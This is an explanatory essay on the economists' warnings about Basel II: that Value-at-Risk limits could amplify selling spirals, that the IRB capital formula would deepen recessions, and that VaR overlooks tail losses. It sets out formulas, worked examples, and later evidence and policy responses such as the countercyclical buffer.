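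If every investor has a limit and the sales are large enough, there may be no price at which anyone is allowed to buy, and the market breaks down. According to the 2001 response, this crash would not have happened without VaR rules. In the model, it can be ruled out only by exempting some investors from the limits.

The same model also provides an argument for VaR rules. Without limits, bold investors borrow too much, since each is too small to notice the effect on the whole economy. If firms then suddenly need cash from their shareholders, the shareholders may not have it, and production collapses. VaR limits make such a collapse less likely. Daníelsson and Zigrand reported both this benefit and the drawbacks in the summary of their 2001 paper. The 2001 response cited the paper but described only the drawbacks, a serious omission in a letter to regulators, whose main concern was to prevent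 collapses.

Other economists got different results from different assumptions. *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* (Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, 2002) found that VaR limits usually made share prices less volatile and large losses rarer, but in some cases made extreme losses more likely. Because VaR does not measure the size of losses in the worst 1% of cases, investors in the model stopped protecting themselves against those cases and gambled instead.

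Daníelsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, later described a model with an exact solution. Banks care only about profit but must keep their VaR within their capital. They trade with "value investors", who buy more as the price falls. Volatility depends on *w*, the size of the value investors relative to the banks' capital:

volatility = fundamental volatility × *w* × e^(−*w*) × Ei(*w*)

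Fundamental volatility is the amount that news alone would cause, and Ei is a standard mathematical function, the exponential integral. The three economists set fundamental volatility at 40% a year, for which the formula gives these values:

| Banks' capital | *w* | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Ample | 1 | 28% |
| Reduced | 2 | 54% |
| Low | 3 | 59% |
| Nearly gone | 10 | 45% |

Banks with ample capital absorb shocks, so volatility is lower than news alone would cause. As they lose capital, their limits force them to sell, and volatility rises above that level. When they have almost no capital left, they are too small to affect the market, and volatility returns towards 40%. The top row is a problem for a regulator who relies on VaR. Measured risk is low there because the banks are strong and buying, but they may be accumulating the same securities they will later have to sell.

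It is hard to derive a policy from these models. Daníelsson, Shin and Zigrand chose their numbers to resemble risky shares rather than estimating them from data. With their formula, volatility never exceeds about one and a half times its fundamental level, which is a large increase but not a catastrophic one. More importantly, the LSE models compare a VaR limit with no limit, while the Committee had to choose between a VaR limit and some other rule. The economists also became a little more careful. The 2001 summary of the simulations warned of worse "financial instability", while the journal version, *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics* (2004), warned that regulation might exacerbate "price fluctuations".

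### October 1987 and October 1998

The LSE group also gave two historical examples. In the 1980s many American investors used portfolio insurance, which meant limiting their losses by selling share futures whenever prices fell. (Futures are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date.) It worked well as long as someone was willing to buy the futures. Daníelsson took the figures from the Brady Commission, the official American inquiry. Investors had insured $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, about 3% of the market. Between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October 1987 the market fell by 10%. The method required $12 billion of sales, but investors had made only $4 billion by the weekend. On Monday the S&P 500 index lost a fifth of its value.

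Economists still disagree about the causes. Richard Roll objected that all the major stock markets crashed together, which an American trading method could hardly explain. Daníelsson replied that other markets follow the American one, and that daily prices are too infrequent to show which moved first. He also took the market's quick recovery as a sign that bad economic news had not caused the crash. This argument is less convincing because, although share prices rebounded over the next two days, the S&P 500 did not return to its August 1987 peak until 1989.

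The other example is the dollar's fall from 131 to 112 yen over two days in October 1998. Interest rates were much lower in Japan than in America, and most traders expected the dollar to rise to 150 yen or more. Banks, hedge funds and even ordinary companies therefore borrowed yen and bought dollar assets, hoping to gain from both the interest and the exchange rate. When the dollar weakened after Russia's default that August, they all had to get out of the same position. Many had left stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level. Each sale pushed the dollar down far enough to trigger the next order.

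Both examples support the idea that shared selling rules deepen a crash. But portfolio insurance and stop-loss orders were private arrangements, and a capital requirement may well work more slowly. The 1996 amendment normally tied the requirement to a 60-day average of VaR, so if VaR doubled overnight, the requirement would rise by less than 2% on the first day. The limits banks set for themselves are a more likely cause of a feedback loop that runs within days.

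### Persaud's herd

Avinash Persaud, who ran research at the bank State Street, had already described how such limits work. Many banks capped their "daily earnings at risk", which is VaR over one day, and sold assets when they exceeded the cap. In *Sending the herd off the cliff edge*, Persaud (2000) considered this practice together with herding, the tendency of bankers to copy one another. He argued that they do so partly because others may know something, and partly because a banker is less likely to lose his job over a mistake if others made it too.

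Suppose many banks have bought both Korean property and British technology shares. Bad news hits the technology shares, and the banks that own the most of them reach their risk limits. They sell both investments, so Korean property falls too, although nothing has happened in Korea. The two markets now move together, which raises the measured risk of banks that own less of either, and those banks begin to sell as well. Zigrand and his colleagues could produce this result without herding, but Persaud needed herding to explain why the banks owned the same investments in the first place.

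As evidence, Persaud counted 78 currency crashes in 72 countries since September 1992, defining a crash as an inflation-adjusted fall of 10% in three months. About 70% of them occurred in just three years. In the latest crisis, trouble had spread from Thailand and Indonesia to Korea, Russia and Brazil, countries that traded little with one another but had the same foreign investors. This pattern is consistent with herding, but it less clearly supports blaming risk limits, since frightened investors might have left even without them. Persaud wrote only that the limits "may explain" the crises.

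Persaud wanted supervisors, who can see the books of many banks, to notice when banks were crowding into the same market and make them set aside extra capital for "strategic risk". Supervisors would not name the market, because doing so would start a rush to sell. Alternatively, banks could buy options from the central bank in good times that would guarantee them cash in a crisis. He also wanted to leave some investors unregulated so that they could buy when prices were near the bottom, and thought hedge funds could fill this role.

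Respected institutions noticed the argument. Persaud's essay won first prize in a competition run by the Institute of International Finance, the association of the world's large banks, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) printed it in the proceedings of a workshop in 2001.

### Why more disclosure might not help

Daníelsson and colleagues thought the case for disclosure, the Committee's third pillar, was much weaker than most people assumed, although publishing more is an obvious solution if the problem is that banks cannot see what the others are doing.

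They did not object to banks telling supervisors more about their positions. A supervisor who knows that many banks own the same asset can raise capital requirements in time, or lend to banks as a crisis begins. But they worried about supervisors then publishing the totals. Banks would rely more on the published figures and less on their own differing information, which would make them more likely to act alike. The figures could also prevent a panic caused by ignorance, so they called the overall effect ambiguous, citing work by Morris and Shin.

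Persaud favoured monthly or quarterly publication of a country's currency reserves but opposed daily publication, because investors who see reserves falling each day will hurry to leave. During the European currency crisis that began in 1992, several rich countries had delayed or disguised their figures.

This was a rather weak objection to Basel II. The third pillar required banks to publish periodic information about their own risks and capital, not market-wide totals of who owned what. Lack of information also did a great deal of harm in 2007 and 2008, when banks stopped lending to one another partly because none of them knew who had the bad mortgages. When American regulators published stress-test results for each of 19 large banks in May 2009, markets became calmer. The authors had allowed for cases in which disclosure helped, but they had not said how to tell them apart from the dangerous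 ones.

### How supervisors replied

Central bankers already accepted part of the premise. In 1999 the Committee on the Global Financial System, another group of central bankers that meets at the BIS, had listed variety among participants as one of five principles for a deep and liquid market. Supervisors disputed the claim that risk models would reduce this variety.

Daníelsson collected replies to the warning. Roger Ferguson, vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in 2002 that its examiners saw banks calculating VaR "in highly diverse ways". Banks also had different customers and appetites for risk, and he thought models would never be the main influence on what they did. Andrew Crockett, who ran the BIS, answered the related charge that the rules would strengthen booms and recessions. He said such behaviour was "endemic to financial systems" with or without regulation. Philippe Jorion,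 an economist who had written a standard textbook on VaR, saw no evidence that VaR destabilised markets and complained that the critics offered no plausible alternative.

Some evidence supported Ferguson. Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien had studied the daily trading revenues of six American banks between January 1998 and March 2000 and found that the average correlation between banks was only 12%. It should have been much higher if the banks had been making the same trades. Daníelsson answered that a two-year average is a poor guide to the few days of a crisis. That is a fair reply, but it made his claim very hard to test before the next crisis.

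By 2003, the closest thing to a response he could cite from the Committee was its July 2002 advice that banks using the IRB approach should run stress tests, in which a bank calculates its losses in an imagined crisis. He thought this did not address the problem, because each bank would still take the other banks' behaviour as given. He wanted supervisors to test the whole system at once. The Committee on the Global Financial System had concluded in 2000 that such tests might be useful in ideal circumstances, but that it was unclear whether those circumstances existed.

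Even a sympathetic official would have had trouble turning the warning into a rule. A bank can calculate VaR from its own positions and past prices. To calculate endogenous risk, it would also need to know what other banks own, how close they are to their limits and who would buy from them. Crises are too rare to estimate these from past data. Under the theory, some investors should be exempt from the limits, but the Committee had spent more than a decade trying to put international banks under the same rules. Persaud's capital charge came closest to a workable rule, but he acknowledged that it required supervisors in many countries to pool confidential data and act together.

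Timing also weakened the LSE group's strongest argument, which applied best to the VaR rule for trading. The Committee had settled that rule in 1996, and it was already in force. In 2001 the Committee was consulting mainly about loans, which banks cannot sell quickly, and the IRB formula used estimates of default rather than daily market prices.

### What the crisis of 2007 to 2009 revealed

In March 2009 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, published *The Turner Review* (2009), its chairman Adair Turner's inquiry for the government. One of its headings is "Misplaced reliance on sophisticated maths". As the trade press reported in *FSA criticises overreliance on quantitative models*, Turner blamed VaR models for using short runs of data and assuming that past patterns would continue. He also made almost the same point as the LSE group, that the models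 assume one firm's reaction to a price fall is too small to move the market and is unrelated to what other firms are doing. When many firms react in the same way, VaR can be low and falling while the danger to the system is growing.

Other inquiries agreed. A group led by Jacques de Larosière, the former French central banker after whom Persaud's prize was named, reported to the European Commission in February 2009 that risk models had underestimated shocks that hit many firms together. That same year Crockett, by then retired from the BIS, argued in a report with Markus Brunnermeier, Goodhart, Persaud and Shin that banks can endanger the system by each trying to make itself safe.

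Officials had now accepted the idea of endogenous risk, but that did not settle whether VaR rules had made the crisis worse. Daníelsson, Shin and Zigrand pointed to research by Shin and Tobias Adrian, who found that the big securities firms cut their borrowing aggressively during the crisis. In a later paper, Adrian and Shin found that these firms had kept their VaR fairly steady relative to their equity by borrowing less as measured risk rose. The bank in the worked example behaves the same way, and this finding is probably the best direct evidence for the warning.

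But firms may behave this way because their lenders insist on it. Another of Turner's headings refers to "ratings, triggers, margins and haircuts", which are mostly terms of private contracts. A haircut is the gap between what a security is worth and what a lender will advance against it. If the haircut on a security worth 100 rises from 2 to 10, the borrower must find another 8 in cash or sell something. Such demands forced firms of every kind to sell in 2008, and would have done so under almost any capital rule. Many of the worst losses would have occurred without a selling spiral, because they came from mortgages that borrowers were never going to repay. According to The Global Treasurer's *The FSA Publishes the Turner Review* (2009), Turner's list of causes included global economic imbalances and financial innovation of little social value, as well as deficient rules on capital and liquidity.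 He recommended that regulators watch the whole system instead of only its separate firms.

### Daníelsson's position today

In *The illusion of control* (2023), Daníelsson disputed a 2017 claim by Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, that reforms had fixed the fault lines that caused the crisis. He disputed it again in *The paradox of perfect supervision* (2025), arguing that most banks now use the standard models of Basel III, the successor to Basel II, so they find the same risks in the same assets and will rush to sell them at the same time. He wants regulators to license banks with different business models and to apply lighter rules to small or specialised ones. In an article for the LSE, he accepted that regulators would then have to abandon the level playing field.

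Daníelsson has since changed his diagnosis. In a 2022 presentation also called *The Illusion of Control*, he named politics, rather than excessive risk-taking by private firms, as the main driver of systemic risk. In December 2024 he wrote on his blog, Models and Risk, that crises do most damage when banks suddenly stop pursuing profit and try to survive, and that regulation cannot remove this instinct. If he is right, banks would rush to sell under any capital rule, and Basel II would be less to blame than the 2001 response implied. He also expects artificial intelligence to make stress that once took days or weeks unfold in minutes or hours.

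Recent crises give him partial support. When the pandemic struck markets in March 2020, banks' VaR jumped, and in April the European Central Bank temporarily reduced a multiplier in the VaR requirement so that banks could keep trading. This suggests that the rule affected their willingness to buy. In September 2022, British pension funds that had used borrowed money to invest in government bonds had to sell them as prices fell, which lowered prices further, until the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of the bonds. In August 2024, traders again rushed to undo investments funded with yen borrowed at low interest rates. Japan's Nikkei share index fell by 12% on 5 August and recovered most of the loss the next day.

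In the last two cases the sellers were mainly funds outside the Basel rules, and no large bank failed in any of the three. A change in the rules for banks also weakens the loop. Since the end of 2011, their capital requirements have included an additional VaR calculated as if markets were in a past crisis. This part of the requirement is already high in calm times and does not jump when volatility does, so it should reduce the extra sales that the risk model causes (11 out of 29 in the example), but not the other 18.

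Supervisors have since tried the test that central bankers set aside in 2000. The Bank of England asked roughly 50 banks, insurers, funds and clearing houses how they would respond to the same severe market shock, then told them how the others had responded and asked again. In the results, published in November 2024, the firms' combined reactions made the shock worse, partly because some funds had counted on borrowing from banks that did not intend to lend.

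## The warning that capital rules would amplify booms and recessions

Daníelsson and colleagues also expected the new rules to do damage more slowly, through ordinary lending.

Few companies default in a boom, so banks estimate low probabilities of default. Under the IRB approach, these estimates reduce capital requirements, and a bank can lend more with the capital it has. In a recession the estimates and the requirements rise, just as defaults are using up the bank's capital. Issuing new shares is expensive then, so the bank lends less, and companies that depend on it invest less or fail. This tendency of a rule to strengthen booms and deepen recessions is called procyclicality. Daníelsson and colleagues concluded that banks would lend too much at the peak of the cycle, when the danger of a systemic crisis is greatest, and too little in the downturn. Cornford's 2001 paper for the United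 Nations trade and development body, *The Basel Committee's Proposals For Revised Capital Standards*, gave the same warning and extended it to cross-border lending.

The 1988 rules could also amplify recessions, because losses reduce a bank's capital under any rule. In New England, the banks that lost the most capital in the 1990–91 recession also cut their lending the most. But the requirement stayed at 8% of a company loan in good years and bad, whereas Basel II would add to the pressure on banks by raising the requirement in recessions.

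### Two meanings of "probability of default"

How much the capital rules amplify booms and recessions depends on what a bank's estimate of default risk is meant to measure. A building firm might have a 0.5% chance of defaulting within a year during a boom and a 2% chance during a recession. A bank with a "point-in-time" system would record 0.5% and later 2%. A bank with a "through-the-cycle" system would use one figure for good and bad years together, perhaps 1%, and change it only if something changed at the firm itself.

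Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) say they rate through the cycle. KMV, a consulting firm whose model many banks used for large borrowers, calculated point-in-time probabilities from a company's share price and debts. In an average year, about 90% of the companies S&P rated stayed in the same grade, roughly twice the share that did so under KMV's model. Banks used both kinds of system, and some mixed them. The LSE group believed that internal ratings seldom tried to look through the cycle, which would make the IRB approach more procyclical than the standardised approach, which used agency ratings.

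### The formula for company loans

The formula that turns a probability of default into a capital requirement rests on a simple picture. A company defaults when its assets become worth less than its debts. The value of those assets depends partly on the state of the economy, which affects all borrowers, and partly on the company's own luck. In a large loan book the luck averages out and the economy does not. Regulators therefore imagine an economy so bad that it occurs only once in a thousand years, and ask what share of the borrowers would default in it. With PD for the probability of default, that share is

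S = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)]

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a certain value, and G is its inverse. G(PD) marks how far a company's assets must fall before it defaults. G(0.999) stands for the thousand-year economy. R, the correlation, measures how strongly the borrower's fortunes depend on the economy:

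R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD)

(This leaves out a term too small to matter.) R runs from 24% for the safest companies down to 12% for the riskiest, because weak companies more often fail for reasons of their own. The capital requirement, as a share of the loan, is then

K = (LGD × S − LGD × PD) × A

LGD is the loss given default. The formula subtracts LGD × PD, the expected loss, because banks are supposed to cover average losses with provisions (money already set aside) and interest income. A is an adjustment for maturity, the time until the borrower must repay. It raises the requirement for longer loans, which leave more time for the borrower to deteriorate:

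A = (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

M is the maturity in years. For the building firm, with the standard LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, the steps are:

| | Boom | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | 0.5% | 2% |
| Correlation R | 21.3% | 16.4% |
| Share defaulting in the thousand-year economy | 9.8% | 19.0% |
| Loss in that economy (45% of the share) | 4.40% | 8.56% |
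| After subtracting the expected loss | 4.17% | 7.66% |
| Maturity adjustment A | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Capital requirement | 5.6% | 9.2% |

The table of sample risk weights in the Committee's 2004 text gives the same results. Multiplying its weights of 69.61% and 114.86% by 8% gives capital requirements of 5.57% and 9.19%, an increase of 65%. A bank that rated borrowers through the cycle and recorded a 1% probability of default throughout would need 7.4% in both years.

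Suppose a bank's whole loan book follows the building firm, and the bank starts with 9 of capital and loses 1 in the recession.

| | Capital | Loans allowed, 1988 rules | Loans allowed, IRB approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 9 | 113 | 162 |
| Recession | 8 | 100 | 87 |

If the bank has lent 100, the 1988 rules require no change in the recession, but the IRB approach requires it to raise more than 1 of new capital or cut its loans by about 12. A bank that had lent the maximum of 162 allowed in the boom would have to cut its lending roughly in half.

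In *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the Basel Committee explained that banks should supply average default probabilities that reflect normal business conditions, which the formula then converts into the default rates of a very bad year. A bank that instead enters point-in-time estimates in a recession counts the bad economy twice, once in its own estimate and again in the formula.

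### How large a swing economists expected

Before Basel II came into force, economists could estimate the effect by using borrowers' past ratings to calculate how much capital the new rules would have required as those ratings changed.

Three Federal Reserve economists, Carpenter, Whitesell and Zakrajšek (2001), reported the most reassuring result in *Capital Requirements, Business Loans, and Business Cycles*. They took the business loans of a typical American bank and moved them between risk weights as often as Moody's had changed its ratings since 1970. The capital requirement did not rise by as much as 1% in any of four recessions, and it fell in the recession of 1970. But they tested only the standardised approach, whose four broad weights ignore most downgrades. They wrote that a lack of historical data made the IRB approach hard to evaluate, so their finding did not address the LSE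 group's main concern.

At the Bank of England, Catarineu-Rabell, Jackson and Tsomocos tested the IRB approach in *Procyclicality and the New Basel Accord* (2002). They applied the rating changes of 5,022 companies between December 1990 and December 1992 to the loan books of several types of large bank. With Moody's ratings, capital requirements rose by 20 to 22% under the formula of January 2001. Nearly all of the increase came from defaulted loans, which would have hurt banks under the old rules too. Requirements on loans still in good standing barely rose, and for some banks they fell. When the researchers instead used a share-price model like KMV's, on a much smaller sample of 282 borrowers, requirements on loans that had not defaulted rose by 18% for an average American bank and by 84% for one with high-quality borrowers. Few large banks had enough capital to absorb an increase of 80%.

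Catarineu-Rabell and colleagues also asked which kind of rating banks would use if free to choose. In their model of the economy, banks did not choose stable ratings, because they earned more from extra lending in good years than they lost from reduced lending in bad years. The researchers suggested that the Committee might have to forbid some rating systems that banks were already using.

*Cyclical implications of the Basel II capital standards* (Kashyap and Stein, 2004), which grew out of consulting work for Deutsche Bank, is probably the most careful of these studies. Kashyap and Stein followed 3,599 companies with S&P ratings and 17,253 in KMV's data from the end of 1998 to the end of 2002, when the American and European economies slowed. Leaving out companies after they defaulted, they found that capital requirements rose by 31% with S&P's ratings. With KMV's model, requirements rose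 by 83% for investment-grade companies (those rated BBB or better) but by only 3% for the rest, because a company that starts with a poor rating can't fall much further without defaulting. Banks with the best borrowers were therefore the most exposed to rising requirements in a downturn.

Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) were also worried. Claudio Borio, Craig Furfine and Philip Lowe argued in 2001 that default models usually look only one year ahead, which makes their estimates swing with the cycle. Lowe and Miguel Segoviano then applied the formula to the ratings that Mexican banks had given their customers after the currency crisis of 1994–95. They found that requirements would have risen by 57 to 70%, depending on whether they counted the worst-rated loans. *The New Basel Capital Accord and the Cyclical Behaviour of Bank Capital*, a Bank of Canada study, also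 found that volatility could increase substantially, with requirements rising in recessions.

| Study | Source of the ratings | Period | Rise in requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues | Moody's, standardised approach | Four recessions, 1970–91 | Under 1% |
| Catarineu-Rabell and colleagues | Moody's | 1990–92 | 20–22%, mostly from defaulted loans |
| Catarineu-Rabell and colleagues | Share-price model | 1990–92 | 18–84% |
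| Segoviano and Lowe | Mexican banks | 1995–99 | 57–70% |
| Kashyap and Stein | S&P | 1998–2002 | 31% |
| Kashyap and Stein | KMV, investment grade | 1998–2002 | 83% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in rating type and borrower quality, but some comes from method. About 15% of the companies in the S&P data disappeared from it before the end of 2002 without a recorded default, and they had probably done worse than average. Kashyap and Stein filled the gaps with the average rating of similar companies that remained. When they used only companies with complete records, as they suspected others had done, their figure fell from 31% to 20%.

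Michael Gordy and Bradley Howells, two American economists, objected that real banks do not keep a fixed set of loans. *Procyclicality and volatility in the financial system* (Taylor and Goodhart, 2004) reports that they simulated a bank that made safer new loans in a downturn. Its capital requirement varied less than half as much, relative to its average, as that of a bank that did not adjust its lending. Kashyap and Stein answered that if the requirement looks stable because the bank has stopped lending to risky companies, the stability results from the very credit squeeze that critics feared. That seems right about the squeeze, but it does not help predict how much capital a real bank would need.

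### From required capital to lending

A higher requirement does not reduce lending if the bank has capital to spare, as most banks did. Between 1998 and 2002, British banks held on average 50% more capital than their supervisor required. Many said they kept the extra capital for a downturn, when raising more would be costly.

Banks' spare capital is the best reason for thinking that the critics exaggerated. Kashyap and Stein accepted part of this argument, but pointed out that banks choose how much spare capital to hold based on the future they expect, and a recession is by definition worse than expected. In the British figures, about half of each change in a bank's requirement soon showed up in its actual capital, which suggests that spare capital absorbed some of the change. Furfine had estimated, with a model fitted to American banks, that raising the requirement by one percentage point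 would immediately lower loan growth by 5.5%. Taylor and Goodhart, who collected this evidence, thought some effect on lending likely but could not say how large. The effect on the economy would also depend on whether companies could borrow elsewhere, for instance by selling bonds, which was easier in America than in most of Europe.

Banks ought to lend less in a recession, because fewer projects are worth financing. Cuts in lending do harm when a shortage of capital makes banks turn down good borrowers.

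### The flatter curve of November 2001

On 5 November 2001, five months after the LSE group's paper, the Committee suggested a new formula. It asked banks to calculate how the formula would change their capital requirements and stressed that it had not yet endorsed the change. Requirements would rise much less steeply with a borrower's risk, so a downgrade would add far less to the capital a bank needed.

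| Probability of default | January 2001 | November 2001 | Final text, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.5% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| 2% | 15.4% | 10.3% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 26.5% | 14.8% | 12.0% |
| 10% | 38.6% | 21.0% | 15.4% |

(The 2001 columns assume an LGD of 50% and include expected losses; the last column assumes 45% and leaves them out.) Under the January formula, the building firm's slide from 0.5% to 2% would have raised the requirement by 141%. The November formula cut this to 75%, and the final one to 65%. Most of the last reduction comes from leaving out expected losses; with them included, the final figure is 74%. Almost all of the flattening had therefore happened by November 2001.

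The Basel Committee gave reasons for this change other than the critics' warnings. *Potential Modifications to the Committee's Proposals* (2001) opens with the aim of ensuring that the foundation IRB approach offers a "modest capital incentive relative to current capital requirements". The Committee had promised this in June, after seeing evidence that the January formula would instead raise requirements. Under the new formula, the requirement at a default probability of 1% was exactly 8%, the same as under the 1988 rules. The Committee also said that "industry feedback" and its own research both supported a lower and flatter curve, and it expected small businesses to benefit. The document did not mention recessions or the business cycle.

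The technical reasons support this account. The January formula used a correlation of 20% for every company, while the new one let it fall from 20% for the safest companies to 10% for the riskiest. Four months later, Catarineu-Rabell and colleagues explained that many loans with high default probabilities were to small and medium-sized businesses, whose troubles more often come from their own circumstances than from the wider economy. The Committee also raised the confidence level from 99.5% to 99.9% and dropped a separate multiplier, which flattened the curve further.

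The capital incentive was thus the stated purpose, and a smaller swing over the cycle was a welcome side effect. Members may well have discussed the cycle in private, since economists at several of their institutions were studying it. Kashyap and Stein noted that the revisions eased the cyclical problem but need not have been made for that reason. In the Bank of England calculation, the new curve did reduce the increase for the high-quality American bank, from 84% to 51%.

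A perfectly flat curve would eliminate the swing, but banks would again need as much capital for a first-class borrower as for a weak one, which was the fault in the 1988 rules that Basel II was supposed to correct.

### Stress tests and longer records

The Committee did announce stress tests in July 2002, giving concern about cyclicality as a reason. The 2004 text told banks to consider at least a mild recession, such as two consecutive quarters of zero growth, and to have enough capital to meet the requirement that would result. It also asked them to assign ratings with conditions over a whole business cycle in mind, and to estimate default probabilities from at least five years of data.

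Taylor and Goodhart doubted that this would be enough. Five years may be shorter than a cycle. Many banks were expected to keep their point-in-time systems, and the British regulator had indicated that it would tolerate them, at least for a time. Stress tests could make matters worse unless they were adjusted to economic conditions. A test that assumes a 30% fall in house prices is too lenient after a long boom and becomes harsher as prices drop. Insurance companies had recently had a similar problem, selling more shares when falling share prices brought them close to failing their solvency tests.

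The final text also worked against its own aim by letting national supervisors, for the first years, allow banks under the foundation approach to start with two years of data instead of five. A European bank that began in January 2007 could have relied on 2005 and 2006, two of the calmest years on record. The drafters knew that short records could mislead, and they set a temporary minimum LGD of 10% for mortgages because house prices can follow very long cycles.

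### A requirement that moves with the economy

Kashyap and Stein wanted the requirement to distinguish fully between safe and risky borrowers at any one moment, but to ease for everyone when bank capital was scarce. They thought that no single curve could do both. Regulators could instead lower the confidence level in a recession, say from 99.9% to 99.5%. The requirement for the building firm with its 2% default probability would then be about 6.2% instead of 9.2%, not far above the 5.6% of the boom. Regulators could also lower the basic 8% requirement to 6%, or auction certificates that allow a bank to fall short of its requirement by a fixed amount for a year.

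Supervisors had good reason to be wary, because a rule that relaxes in bad times can become an excuse for propping up failing banks. Kashyap and Stein replied that officials will relax the rule in a severe recession anyway, so it's better to settle in advance by how much. Daníelsson and his LSE colleagues had considered a similar idea in 2001 and were less enthusiastic. They observed that business cycles are hard to predict, and that countries such as Britain and Germany were separating bank supervision from monetary policy, which would leave supervisors unsure whether the cycle was their responsibility. They asked the Committee to give the problem more thought but offered no solution.

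### German lending after September 2008

The IRB approach had only just begun when the crisis broke, so it cannot have contributed much to the boom. Germany offers a good test of the warning about recessions. From 2007, German banks moved their loans to the IRB approach one portfolio at a time, as the supervisor approved each model. When the failure of Lehman Brothers hit the German economy in September 2008, many banks had some company loans under the IRB approach and others under fixed requirements, and many companies had loans of both kinds.

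Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Paul Wachtel used this overlap in *Pro-Cyclical Capital Regulation and Lending*. They found that capital requirements for the IRB loans rose by about half a percentage point, and that banks reduced these loans by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than the loans with fixed requirements. The effect on the companies' total borrowing was even stronger, so they did not make up the difference by borrowing from other banks. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because comparing loans to the same company largely rules out that lending fell because weaker companies wanted to borrow less.

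The swing of half a percentage point was far smaller than the 3.6 points for the building firm, and closer to what the studies with agency ratings had predicted. Requirements also rise less if banks understate their default estimates, but that kind of stability would be undesirable. Lending fell strikingly far in response to so small a change, about as much as Furfine's model would suggest. For the European Union as a whole, the European Commission reported in 2016 that it had found only weak evidence that the capital rules amplified the cycle. But new rules had by then been raising requirements everywhere for several years, which makes a cyclical effect difficult to isolate.

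### The countercyclical buffer

In December 2010 the Committee adopted a version of what the economists had proposed. Basel III includes a countercyclical buffer, an additional requirement that national authorities raise while credit is growing too fast and remove when trouble comes. It normally ranges from 0 to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. The guide for setting it comes from research at the BIS and uses the credit gap, the amount by which the ratio of private debt to national income exceeds its long-run trend:

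buffer = 2.5% × (credit gap − 2) ÷ 8

with the gap in percentage points. The buffer is zero for gaps up to 2 and reaches its maximum at 10, so a gap of 6 suggests a buffer of 1.25%. Authorities may depart from the guide. Banks usually get a year to meet an increase, while a reduction takes effect at once.

The buffer is added to the requirement from the IRB formula and does not change the formula itself. With the full 2.5% buffer in force during the boom, the building firm's loan would need 7.3% capital rather than 5.6%. If the authority then removed the buffer in the recession, the requirement would rise to 9.2%, an increase of 1.9 points instead of 3.6. Even at its maximum, the buffer offsets only about half of the increase in this example.

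Many countries left the countercyclical capital buffer at zero for most of the 2010s, so they had nothing to release when the pandemic arrived in March 2020. Britain cut its rate from 1% to zero and cancelled a planned increase to 2%, and Sweden cut its rate from 2.5% to zero. Lending to companies grew that spring, but governments were guaranteeing many of the loans, so the episode is weak evidence of how well the buffer works by itself.

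The pandemic's main lesson was about when to build the buffer, because the credit gap could not have predicted a virus. A growing number of authorities now keep the buffer above zero in ordinary times so that they can release it in a crisis, whatever the cause. The Bank of England regards 2% as the normal rate and returned to it in July 2023. Keeping a buffer in ordinary times partly answers the LSE group's objection about forecasting, since an authority needs only to recognise a crisis once it has begun. The United States had never set the buffer above zero by the end of 2025.

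## The warning that Value-at-Risk overlooks the largest losses

Daníelsson and colleagues also thought VaR was a poor measure of risk even for a bank whose sales never move prices. They listed several statistical faults and told the Committee that existing methods could fix all of them, which proved too optimistic.

### Losses beyond the threshold

The 99% VaR is the loss at which the worst 1% of outcomes begins, but it does not measure how bad those outcomes are. A position with a VaR of $1 million could have a maximum loss of $1.1 million or $100 million. A bank could exploit this by moving risk beyond the threshold.

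How much this gap matters depends on how losses are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, losses beyond VaR are usually only a little larger than VaR. Real market losses fit a power law better, under which the chance of losing more than a large amount *x* shrinks roughly in proportion to *x*^(−θ). A smaller θ means more extreme losses. After the crisis, Paul Embrechts, one of the seven signatories of 2001, returned to the subject with other mathematicians in *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (Embrechts, Puccetti and colleagues, 2014). They put θ at 3 to 5 for market prices and at 0.5 to 1 for insured catastrophes. The table below gives their power-law figures, with the same calculation for the bell curve in the first row.

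| Shape of the losses | Average loss in the worst 1%, as a multiple of 99% VaR |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1.15 |
| Power law, θ = 4 | 1.49 |
| Power law, θ = 3 | 1.64 |
| Power law, θ = 2 | 2.11 |
| Power law, θ = 1.1 | 11.15 |

The average loss beyond the Value-at-Risk (VaR) threshold is roughly one and a half times VaR for ordinary trading, but VaR is almost useless for some other risks.

The LSE group also found the 99% level odd, because daily losses should exceed it about 2.5 times a year, while the systemic failures that capital is supposed to prevent are extremely rare. This comparison was a little unfair, because the 1996 amendment required a bank to hold at least three times its average ten-day VaR, or about 9.5 times its one-day VaR. A loss that just reached the daily threshold would therefore use up only about a tenth of the required capital.

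Gerhard Stahl, a German bank supervisor, had justified the multiplier of three mathematically. If losses and gains are symmetric, the chance of losing more than *k* standard deviations is at most 1 ÷ (2*k*²), however heavy the tails. Setting this to 1% gives *k* = 7.07, about three times the 2.33 for a normal distribution. The multiplier therefore protects a bank that has assumed the wrong shape for its distribution of losses, provided that it has estimated the standard deviation correctly. But the bank that can lose $1.1 million still needs the same capital as the one that can lose $100 million.

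### From one day to ten

Most banks calculated ten-day VaR by multiplying one-day VaR by the square root of ten. If daily price changes are independent and equally volatile, ten of them together have ten times the variance of one, and so √10 times the standard deviation. VaR grows by the same factor only if price changes also follow the bell curve. Daníelsson and colleagues objected that markets violate both conditions.

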